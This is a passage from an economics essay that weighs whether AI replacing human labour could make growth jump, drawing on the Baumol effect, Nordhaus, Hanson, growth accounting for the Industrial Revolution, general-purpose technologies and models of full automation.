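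The sector's contribution to growth would last only if buyers kept spending the same share of their income on durable goods while the relative price of those goods fell by more than 10 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, the sector's share would halve in about 14 years, and most of its contribution would eventually disappear. Foerster and colleagues also find that no sector added steadily and significantly to trend growth over seventy years. The multiplier stays moderate because machine makers still need workers. If machines could build machines without workers, x would have no limit, but that advance would be the replacement of labour.

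### Sectors that sell to other firms

Under the Baumol effect, economic growth slows as workers move into services whose productivity rises slowly. Baumol had in mind services that consumers buy directly. Nicholas Oulton's 2001 article *Must the Growth Rate Decline?* showed that the effect can reverse for services sold mostly to other businesses, such as accounting, design and advertising. Moving workers into these services can raise the growth of the whole economy, provided that the services' productivity is rising at all.

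Suppose carmakers sell 100 dollars of cars, which make up all of GDP, and get 2 percent more from their inputs each year. They buy 20 dollars of services from design firms whose productivity grows by 0.5 percent a year. The Domar weights are 100 and 20 percent, so total productivity grows by 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1 percent a year. If the carmakers contract out more design work and buy 40 dollars of services, growth rises to 2.2 percent, because consumers still benefit fully from the carmakers' progress and now benefit more from the designers' progress.

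Growth in this example can never exceed 2.5 percent, the rate it would approach if design firms employed nearly all workers. Oulton's result is a good reason to doubt that the shift towards business services must slow growth, but it doesn't make a jump more likely. Foerster and colleagues estimate that professional and business services have the second-largest multiplier of all sectors, but that their productivity has grown by only 0.36 percent a year. Even weighted at three times the sector's 9 percent share of GDP, that productivity growth adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual GDP growth.

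### Products that can replace other things

A sector can also outgrow its present share of GDP if σ is above one. Its share of spending should then rise as its price falls. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) checked this for information technology. He defines a singularity as growth that accelerates without limit, and he takes growth of 20 percent a year as a sign that it has arrived.

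Nordhaus first examined American consumer spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, and this shift lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The combined share of six kinds of "new economy" spending, including telecommunications and internet services, did rise as their prices fell, but he found no consistent evidence that the lower prices caused the rise. Even if consumers switched readily to whatever became cheaper, the economy's growth would only rise to that of its fastest sector.

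Growth can accelerate without limit only if information technology can replace other inputs in production. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labour, and technology that makes capital 10 percent more effective each year. Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and the growth rate exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. He then looked for early signs of this in US data.

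| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one | – |
| Accelerating productivity | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | – |
| Rising share of income for capital | Yes: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
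| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No | – |
| Rising share of information technology in the capital stock | Yes, but slowly | More than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured progress appearing as faster productivity growth outside information technology | No | – |

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. His projected dates are the weakest part of the evidence because he extends past trends in a straight line, a method he calls primitive, while the process he is looking for would speed up. The same tests, applied in the first decades of his simulated economy, would probably also have shown small changes and distant dates. They can show that acceleration had not begun by about 2015, when his data end, but they are a poor guide to when it might begin. Capital's rising share may also have other causes, such as housing.

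Like Jerbashian, he finds that the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above one, although the elasticity for equipment may have dropped below one after 2000.

### Could AI differ from earlier computing?

Computers' falling share of income is a more direct test, and Jones and Tonetti cite it as evidence of a low elasticity. In their data for American private business, the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s.

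The fall is surprisingly small, though. Productivity in the computer industry has grown more than 10 percentage points a year faster than in private business as a whole. If computers became 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else for 25 years, and nothing else changed, their share would fall from 4.3 percent to about 1.2 percent at σ = 0.5 and to about 0.7 percent at σ = 0.3. Something else must have held the share up, probably computers taking over new tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

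Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the growth in private-business TFP between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950. The figure is rough, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".

AI could therefore differ from earlier computing by taking over new tasks much faster than falling prices reduce its share of GDP. Earlier computers mostly took over routine work, such as bookkeeping, that people could describe in exact rules. Nordhaus argues that a machine that replaces human intelligence would differ in kind from steam or electricity, which multiplied people's work. For example, labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but has no limit when the aircraft needs none.

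Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. The second simulation assumes that AI will affect the whole economy, so it can't be evidence that it will.

A few years of rising spending on AI would not be conclusive, because the computer share also rose during the late-1990s boom and then fell back. A lasting rise while prices kept falling would be much stronger evidence. Since wages are most of income, a share that grew from a few percent to more than half would have to come largely out of wages. AI would then be replacing labour in many sectors, as Hanson's argument requires.

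### Value that GDP leaves out

Statisticians may miss some output that belongs in GDP, such as the improvement in a phone that costs the same as last year's model. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, has argued that official figures overlook much of Silicon Valley's progress. Nordhaus accepts that they understate growth in several sectors. But if the technology that firms buy were improving much faster than the figures show, the industries that use it would have an unexplained rise in measured productivity. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind up to 2014.

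GDP leaves out other benefits by design. A new cancer drug adds to GDP what patients and insurers pay for it and, later, what the survivors produce, but not the value of the extra years of life. Economists estimate that value from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. In his work on catastrophic risks from AI, Jones uses a value of 10 million dollars per life, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars, more than a year's GDP per person. The figure works equally well for disease, so a medical advance that spared everyone a 1 percent risk of death would be worth more than the country's annual GDP.

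By this standard, a small sector can matter far more than its share of GDP. Such a benefit would show that output is an incomplete measure of how much an advance improves people's lives, but it would not refute Hanson's claim, which is about the growth of output.

Even on a broader measure, the gains from progress in medicine alone would be limited. Slightly fewer than one in a hundred Americans dies each year. By Jones's arithmetic, preventing all of those deaths would be worth a little under 100,000 dollars per person per year, which is roughly GDP per person. The combined value of output and longer life would about double, and medicine could then add no more by preventing deaths. This estimate is rough because it takes the value people place on small risks of death and applies it to ending all mortality.

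## Did past accelerations in growth come from one sector or from many?

Modern statistics show no jump in growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum that no technology of those years had much visible effect on the figures. The only known jumps are much older, and scholars still disagree about how they happened.

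### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson divides human history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, and treats growth within each era as roughly steady.

| Era | What the figures count | Time to double | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, about 2 million years | People | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | People and output | about 900 years | about 250 times |
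| Industry, the past few centuries | Output | about 15 years | about 60 times |

He estimated the growth rate of the foraging era from population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans in 2 million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, each taking nearly a quarter of a million years. For later periods he used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the past 7,000 years. Switching from population to output makes little difference while most people live near subsistence, because twice as many people then produce about twice as much.

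In Hanson's account, the change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry took a few centuries, in each case less time than the economy had previously needed to double. He doesn't claim to know which inventions caused these changes, but he argues that they must have been far more potent than fire, writing or computers, which appeared within an era without changing its growth rate. Two changes are a very small sample, and Hanson warns against confidently expecting every pattern to continue.

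### How good are the early figures?

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy, so that a world twice as large grew twice as fast. Ben Garfinkel tested this idea in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is hardly any evidence it was already speeding up before then.

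Even modest errors in population estimates matter, because early growth was so slow. Suppose historians estimate that a population doubled in the 1,500 years after AD 1, but the true starting population was 1.5 times their estimate. Then the population grew by only a third, and its doubling time was about 3,600 years instead of 1,500. One commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted that an error of this size could remove the apparent acceleration after AD 1, and thought the real errors could easily be larger.

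Hanson's rates are averages over whole eras, so they are less sensitive to such errors. If the foragers had started with 1,000 or 100,000 people instead of 10,000, their average doubling time would have been about 170,000 or 380,000 years, respectively, still far longer than under farming. But an average can't show that growth was steady within an era or that it changed abruptly at the end, and Hanson's account of sudden switches depends on both.

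The main alternative is that growth accelerated continuously, because more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and more output fed more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates in DeLong's data rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with this pattern.

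A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* objected that Garfinkel had tested too strict a version of the hypothesis. In Kremer's version, the growth rate is proportional to output, but growth also accelerates without limit if the rate is proportional to output raised to any power B above zero. The commenter estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by 46 percent, so each doubling would take about 68 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into little more than three times the length of the first. Such a process must break down at some point. According to an essay from the foundation Open Philanthropy, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and, evidently as a joke, projected an infinite population in 2026.

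The better data since 1500 don't settle whether growth accelerated continuously or in steps. The growth rate rose gradually over several centuries, which fits a continuous acceleration better, but the slowdown of recent decades fits a constant growth rate within an era better. A continuous acceleration would have come from the growing number of people with ideas rather than from an advance in any one sector, while an acceleration in steps would have needed something to start each step.

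### How a small group of farmers could start a jump

Farming began among a few of the world's 4 million foragers, so that jump in growth started in a small part of the economy. Suppose farmers were 1 percent of the world's population and doubled every 900 years, while foragers doubled every 250,000 years. The farmers would outnumber the foragers after about 6,000 years. By then, the total population's growth rate would have risen almost 40-fold, even though neither group's own growth rate had changed.

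The result depends on adding the two groups together. Another comment on Garfinkel's post describes total food as the food people find plus the food they make, so the part that grows faster eventually determines the growth rate of the total. A fast-growing product can take over an economy when its elasticity of substitution with other products is far above one, as it is for grain and game. Food was also most of what anyone consumed. The first farmers were few, but they had a better way of doing most of the economy's work, so farming is not an exception to Hanson's rule about small sectors.

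### How broad was the Industrial Revolution?

The Industrial Revolution is a harder case, because its most famous inventions were in cotton spinning, iron making and steam power, which were small parts of the British economy in 1760. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) reports that British output grew by 0.6 percent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73. Over the same periods, total factor productivity growth rose from zero to 0.3 and then 0.75 percent a year. Output growth therefore quadrupled, enough to count as a growth jump, although this took several decades and part of the rise came from a growing workforce.

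Crafts and Knick Harley attribute the Industrial Revolution to technical change in only a few industries. In Allen's (2010) summary, they claim that productivity growth in 1801–31 occurred only in the famous industries. Peter Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, contrasted this view with the traditional one, that the economy and society changed broadly, and used trade data to decide between them.

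Temin's test relies on David Ricardo's theory that countries export the goods they make comparatively cheaply. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain's other manufactures would have become relatively expensive, and Britain should have started to import them. But it kept exporting many of them, so Temin argued that the industries making them must have improved too.

Harley and Crafts (2012), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, rejected this conclusion, using a computer model of Britain and its trading partners. Britain's population was growing quickly and its farmland was limited, so it needed more imported food and had to export more goods to pay for it. Many of its older exports were also distinctive products without close foreign equivalents. In the simulation, exports of other traded manufactures rise 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841 without any technical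 progress in making them, close to the actual 2.1-fold rise. The model is much less accurate for metal goods, whose exports rise 31-fold in the simulation, compared with an actual rise of 4.5-fold. Britain's trade is therefore compatible with technical progress in either a few industries or many.

In *Too Much Revolution* (2000), a chapter of teaching notes, the economic historian Gregory Clark breaks down British productivity growth between 1760 and 1860 by sector, weighting each sector by its share of the economy.

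| Sector | Productivity growth (percent a year) | Share of workers in 1861 (percent) | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning and weaving | 2.5 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Iron, steel, steam engines and railways | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Roads, canals and ships | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| Farming | 0.64 | 19 | 0.16 |
| Rest of the economy | 0.0 | 64 | 0.02 |
| Total | – | 100 | 0.55 |

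Textiles account for 40 percent of the total. Clark thinks even this understates how narrow progress was, because he estimates from his own data on rents, wages and prices that farm productivity grew by only 0.20 percent a year. Using that figure and leaving the other rows unchanged would lower the total to about 0.44 points, half of it from textiles.

The row for the rest of the economy is the most doubtful. It covers nearly two thirds of workers, and slow progress in shops, workshops and services is hard to detect in the surviving records. Allen thinks many industries besides the famous ones clearly became more productive between 1500 and 1850, whatever happened in 1801–31. In a later chapter for the *Cambridge History of Capitalism*, Harley also wrote that textiles, iron and engineering "contributed only modestly" and that the usual account focuses on too few technologies and too short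 a period.

### Could cotton have started the jump?

If progress in the Industrial Revolution was confined to a few small industries, then growth was also slow, so the period may be a weaker counterexample to Hanson than it looks. Clark estimates that output per person grew 0.5 percent a year between 1760 and 1861, and finds that productivity grew most slowly before 1800, in the decades of the great inventions. Textiles contributed 0.22 percentage points a year, which alone would have raised output by about 25 percent in a century, roughly what we would expect from an industry with that share of the economy.

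If growth accelerated in many industries at once, something must have affected all of them, which supports Hanson's view that a jump needs a general cause. But that cause need not have been a technology. Allen argues that the incentives to invent applied to all industries, including those without famous inventions.

Cotton might also have started a jump that other industries then sustained. The industry hardly existed in 1760, and its share of the economy grew as its prices fell, the opposite of the Baumol effect. Harley and Crafts report that the price of cotton goods relative to wages fell by a factor of about 7.5 between 1770 and 1841, while British cotton exports grew about 250-fold. Larger and richer populations abroad explain some of this growth, but demand must also have been very elastic.

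Britain could sell so much more because its mills took customers from spinners and weavers in other countries. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) finds that trade had only a small effect on British welfare in the 1760s but a very large one in the 1850s. One country can avoid the Baumol effect by exporting until its industry has captured most of the world market, but Hanson expects a jump in world output, and the world as a whole has nobody to export to.

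Cotton's influence on other sectors is harder to assess. In Clark's table, farming and traditional transport together contributed 0.27 points, more than textiles did, and spinning machines do not improve roads or fields. Clark attributes most of the progress in transport to better organisation. However, growth accounting records each gain in the industry where it occurs, so it would not show cotton's influence if, for example, engineers learned to build better machines for the mills and then used the same skills in other industries.

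Cotton, a small industry with elastic demand, helped start the acceleration but could not have kept growth high by itself. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes efficiency growth rising from almost zero to nearly 1 percent a year within about fifty years of 1800. Clark (2024), also titled *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that it had reached rates typical of modern England or the United States by 1860. Those rates have lasted far longer than the cotton boom, and steady growth over the following century and a half required progress in many other industries.

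### General-purpose technologies

In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out a theory of how an invention from one industry can transform many others. They called such inventions general-purpose technologies. These technologies are used widely across the economy, keep improving for a long time, and lead the industries that adopt them to develop their own inventions.

The last property creates a feedback loop between the makers and users of the technology. A better steam engine gives mill owners a reason to design machinery that uses it. That machinery increases the demand for engines, so engine makers invest in further improvements. Each side bears the full cost of its own inventions but passes part of the benefit to the other, so both invest less than would be best for the economy, and each may wait for the other to move first.

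Crafts has estimated how much steam, electricity and computing contributed to growth. He adds up three effects:

contribution = (income share of the new equipment × growth of that equipment) + (output share of the industry that makes it × growth of that industry's TFP) + spillovers

Spillovers are productivity gains in the industries that use the technology, beyond what they pay for the equipment. The capital of American electric utilities earned 2.4 percent of national income and grew by 8.8 percent a year between 1899 and 1929, so it contributed 0.21 percentage points a year to growth. The table combines his estimates for steam with those for the other technologies from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*.

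| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 alone | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
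| Computing and communications, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The steam figures refer to output per worker and leave out spillovers, as do those for computing. The electricity figures include an estimate of spillovers. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts thinks adds a little under 0.2 points to the computing figure before 1995. There is no such adjustment for steam or electricity. The estimates also don't subtract what the same money would have produced in other investments.

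### Why the effects took so long

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

Early steam engines were too expensive for most users. The engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that his did with 12.5. By the middle of the nineteenth century, high-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds, but they required stronger boilers and a better understanding of heat. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam can't have caused the first acceleration of British growth, since it contributed only 0.02 percentage points a year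 as late as 1800–30. New technology in general could have caused it, because *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to technological change, including improvements that reached firms through new equipment.

Electricity was faster, with its main effect on American growth coming about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. At first, many factories replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper buildings. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent in 1919–29. Crafts uses a comparison of industries that attributes 2.4 points of manufacturing's growth in the 1920s to the new motors, or about 0.7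 points for the whole economy. Without these spillovers into manufacturing, electricity would have contributed only about 0.3 points a year in that decade.

Such reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning the factory. Output falls by 10 percent, and so does measured productivity, because statisticians don't count the new design as output. If the redesign later lets all 100 workers produce 20 percent more than at the start, measured productivity rises from 90 to 120 percent of its original level, a gain of a third. The figures understate progress during the redesign and overstate it afterwards. A poor early record is therefore weak evidence against a new technology, although some technologies that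 start poorly never improve.

### The steady 2 percent

Electricity and computing are a problem for the positive half of Hanson's argument. Both spread to nearly every sector, yet American output per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year for about 150 years. It rose nearly twentyfold over that time, but its growth rate never rose several-fold. So being general-purpose is not enough for a technology to produce a jump in growth.

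Part of the explanation is that new technologies replaced older sources of growth. Crafts's figures imply that American output per person grew by about 2.1 percent a year in the 1920s, when electricity contributed almost 1 point a year, compared with an average of 2.0 percent for 1899–1929. Electricity contributed 0.4 points more in the 1920s than over the whole period, but everything else contributed 0.3 points less. Computing contributed slightly more in 1991–95 than in 1974–90, while growth per person fell from about 2.3 to 1.4 percent. Growth rose to 3.3 percent in the late 1990s, but only for a few years. Without electricity and computers, growth might well have fallen below 2 percent, so steady growth doesn't mean that they had no effect.

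New sources of growth replaced older ones, which explains why the growth rate held up but not why it never jumped. Hanson attributes the lack of a jump to machines having so far mostly aided workers. The tasks in an economy are mostly complements, so a machine that takes over some of them makes the others more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, but they raised the wages of the machinists and designers whom the car factories still needed. Electric motors and computers spread across most sectors, but each did only some of the tasks and people had to do the rest, so adding machines increased the need for workers without increasing their number.

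This answer fits the record, but the record can't confirm it, because no past technology has replaced human labour in general. The two known jumps happened without such a replacement, so it can't be the only possible cause of a jump. They did resemble it in one respect, because extra output before the twentieth century usually fed a larger population, which increased the supply of workers and of people with ideas. In the last century or so, as Open Philanthropy's essay points out, families in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer. This link between output and the number of workers was therefore breaking down as electricity and computing spread.

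## Why would machines that replace labour raise the growth rate and not only the level?

If machines could do all human work, an economy could use its output to build more machine workers, which would restore the old link between output and the number of workers. The growth rate could then stay higher, by an amount that depends mostly on what the machines cost and how much people save.

### Why saving alone cannot keep growth going

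In the Solow model, the standard model of economic growth, people save part of each year's output and turn it into capital, such as buildings and machines. They can't turn output into more workers, so adding capital has diminishing returns.

Suppose that capital earns a third of income, each dollar of capital yields 0.4 dollars of output a year, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out annually. The yield is close to that of the United States, which had a GDP of about 29 trillion dollars in 2024 and has roughly 70 trillion dollars of capital. In the first year the capital stock grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3 percent, but output grows by only 1 percent because there are no extra workers, so each dollar of capital yields slightly less. When the yield has fallen to 0.25, saving only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. By then the capital stock has doubled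 and output has risen by about 26 percent. If people saved half of output, output would double before growth stopped.

Both gains are level effects. Only better technology can keep output per person growing in this model.

### When machines do all the work

If machines do all the work, doubling the capital stock doubles the workforce along with its equipment, so output doubles too. Output is then proportional to capital:

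Y = A × K

Here K is all capital, including the machine workers, and A is the output that each dollar of capital yields in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and capital wears out at rate d, capital and output both grow at the same rate:

growth rate = s × A − d

Nothing in this formula shrinks as the economy gets larger, so growth doesn't fade.

| A | Saving (percent of output) | Depreciation (percent a year) | Growth (percent a year) | Time for output to double |
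|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 23 years |
| 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 11 | 6.6 years |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 35 | 2.3 years |

In the first row, machines have replaced every worker, yet the economy grows no faster than many do today. So a fully general advance is not enough to cause a growth jump. Either machine workers must also be cheap, which makes A large, or technology must keep raising A as the economy grows. If A started at 0.4 and rose by 2 percent a year, with saving at 20 percent, growth would reach 11 percent after 35 years and 27 percent after 70. Such growth is explosive in the theoretical sense because the rate keeps rising.

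Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). In the latest revision, from September 2025, they conclude that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if nobody automated research. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so.

Replacing labour may still raise only the level of output if machines can't help make more machines. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation combined with capital accumulation can make output grow without limit in a finite time, but with a fixed capital stock growth eventually stops. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly finds that growth levels off once AI has replaced all the workers it can in making final goods, but continues if the AI industry also replaces its own workers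 with AI.

### How cheap must a machine worker be?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the maximum cost of a machine worker at which growth would exceed 30 percent a year without any improvement in technology. In their model, investors divide their money between machine workers and other capital, and human and machine labour together account for 70 percent of output. With a saving rate of 20 percent, the maximum cost is about 15,000 dollars per machine worker.

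Their formula also gives an A of about 0.4 if a machine worker costs 100,000 dollars, 0.8 at 37,000 dollars and 1.5 at 15,000 dollars. Each halving of the cost raises A by about 60 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 computations a second. At 2023 prices, hardware of that speed cost about 15,000 dollars, which is at the threshold. They also consider a higher estimate of 10^16 computations a second, which would raise the cost to 150,000 dollars and lower A to 0.3. With saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy would then grow by only 1 percent a year. The result could therefore be anything from slower growth than today's to a growth jump, depending on which estimate of the brain is right. Both costs hold only if the software is as efficient as the brain.

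The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial robot can cost around 100,000 dollars. It also ignores any rise in chip prices as demand grows and treats depreciation as negligible. If machines wore out at 30 percent a year, which is plausible for computer chips, people would have to save about 40 percent of output. But the price of a given amount of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. It would fall tenfold in little more than eight years at that pace, so cost is a weaker objection if capable AI is still a decade or more away.

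Firms would start to use machine workers long before they were cheap enough to cause a jump in growth, so profitable machine workers would not be a sign that a jump is near. According to a condition in Trammell and Korinek, if capital earns a third of income, a machine that can replace any worker is worth building once it costs less than twice the capital that the average worker uses. American workers have about 420,000 dollars of capital each, so the limit would be around 850,000 dollars, before running costs. At that price, A, the yearly output per dollar of capital, would be only about 0.1. Saving 20 percent of output would then add about 2 percent to the capital stock each year, which is less than depreciation of 5 percent.

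The saving rate may change too. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that wages pay for part of today's investment, so automation could shrink one of its own sources of funding. They define "breakaway" as the point where saving from the income of capital and machine workers can pay for further automation. Machines may be technically able to reproduce themselves before this point. People who live mainly on capital income now save more than wage earners do, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving, but it could lower saving if most of the capital belonged to retired people who were spending their wealth.

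### Hanson's reasons for faster growth

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up once machines could do most important mental tasks:

1. Building a machine takes much less time than raising and educating a person. Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
2. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. If most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall just as fast.
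3. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster than they have so far.

The first reason is that labour becomes something the economy can accumulate, as in Y = AK, while the other two involve A rising over time. Hanson expected the first copy of an emulated brain to cost millions of dollars and the millionth perhaps thousands or less, which would be well below Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold.

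He had already put the first two reasons into a model in 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives each input a fixed weight, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. He assumes that general technology improves 1 percent a year, the human population grows 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. Steady growth is then

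growth = (growth of general technology + weight of human labour × population growth + weight of computers × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − weight of other capital − weight of computers)

When machines replace people, the weight of human labour passes to computers. The last row below applies the same formula with constant computer prices.

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
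| Weight of human labour | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of computers | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Weight of other capital | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Growth (percent a year) | 4.3 | 45 |
| Growth if computer prices stayed constant (percent a year) | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, but only if machines replace workers and computer prices fall. Falling computer prices add little to growth while computers have a weight of 0.02, and replacing workers adds only 1.4 percentage points if computer prices don't fall. If computer prices halved every two and a half years, growth would still reach about 37 percent.

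Hanson meant these numbers to be conservative. The weights add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input would produce less than double the output. He also assumed, less cautiously, that capital never wears out and that new machines are available immediately.

If people still did some jobs, and those jobs kept a weight of 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months, which would still be a growth jump. But fixed weights imply an elasticity of substitution of one. With a lower elasticity, the remaining human jobs would slow growth much more. Jones argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

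Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, which corresponds to his third reason. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive to a shift of 1 percent of output is of little use as a forecast, and Hanson based his conclusions on the simpler version.

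### Increasing returns from better technology

Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general argument for accelerating growth. Doubling the number of factories, machines and workers should by itself double output. But an economy twice as large can also spend twice as much on research, and the resulting ideas can improve all the factories at once, so output should more than double.

Research effort has diminishing returns, but they would have to be very strong to cancel this advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

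output = T × K^β

where T is the level of technology and β (beta) is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that the economy can accumulate rise by 1 percent. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort eventually raises T by about 25 percent (a factor of 2^0.32). Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than one, so β must exceed 0.68.

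If people are still needed and only capital can accumulate, β is about a third. Doubling capital and research spending would then raise output by about 57 percent, even if research needed no people. Each round of investment brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, so growth fades. If machines replace all workers, β is close to one, and the same doubling multiplies output by about two and a half.

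This is the best theoretical reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising after full automation. The estimate of 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find. But the argument applies estimates from an economy that has grown a few percent a year to one that grows ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this, and give about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30 percent a year this century.

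Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the objection that people might not consume all the extra output. Doubling the population can double output because twice as many people eat, travel and live in houses, but if the number of machine workers doubles instead, each person would have to consume twice as much, which may require new or better products. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without new technology. This answers the objection for houses and travel, but not for services that the rich buy from other people, unless machines can provide those too.

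### Would automating the machine makers be enough?

Growth could in theory continue even if machines replaced people only in making machines. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, Rebelo (1991) showed that lasting growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that the economy can produce using only inputs it can accumulate. Trammell and Korinek describe a simple version with two sectors. In one, machines make machines without workers. In the other, machines and people together make everything consumers buy.

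Suppose half of all capital makes more machines, each dollar of that half yields 0.8 dollars of new machines a year, and 5 percent of all capital wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 35 percent a year. The effect on consumption depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in the consumer sector.

- If the elasticity is one and capital earns a third of that sector's income, consumption grows a third as fast as the machines, by about 12 percent a year. Investment makes up a quarter of GDP in this example, so GDP grows by about 17.5 percent.
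- If the elasticity is 0.5, consumption can never rise by more than 50 percent, the same ceiling as in the earlier table for tasks with a third of all costs. After 23 years there would be a thousand times as many machines, but consumption would have almost stopped growing.

In the second case, the Baumol effect would keep measured GDP growth low too, because machines would become very cheap once adding more of them hardly helped to produce haircuts or hospital stays. Private investors would then have little reason to keep building machines, although governments might do so for military purposes.

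Automating the core would also take a much more general advance than the phrase "machine making" suggests, because Rebelo's condition rules out indirect human inputs as well as direct ones. Robots would have to mine the ore, run the power stations, drive the trucks, design the chips and repair one another. Robots that could do all this could probably do many jobs in hospitals and hotels too. Rebelo's model is still an exception to the claim that no single sector could make growth jump, but the advance would have to cover a very wide range of tasks. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence so far of such an acceleration in the supply chains for robots and computers.

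In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call growth of this kind an "industrial explosion". They expect industrial output to double every few years, or even every few months, once robots can replace nearly all skilled manual work. In one of their examples, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of the factories are building new ones at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

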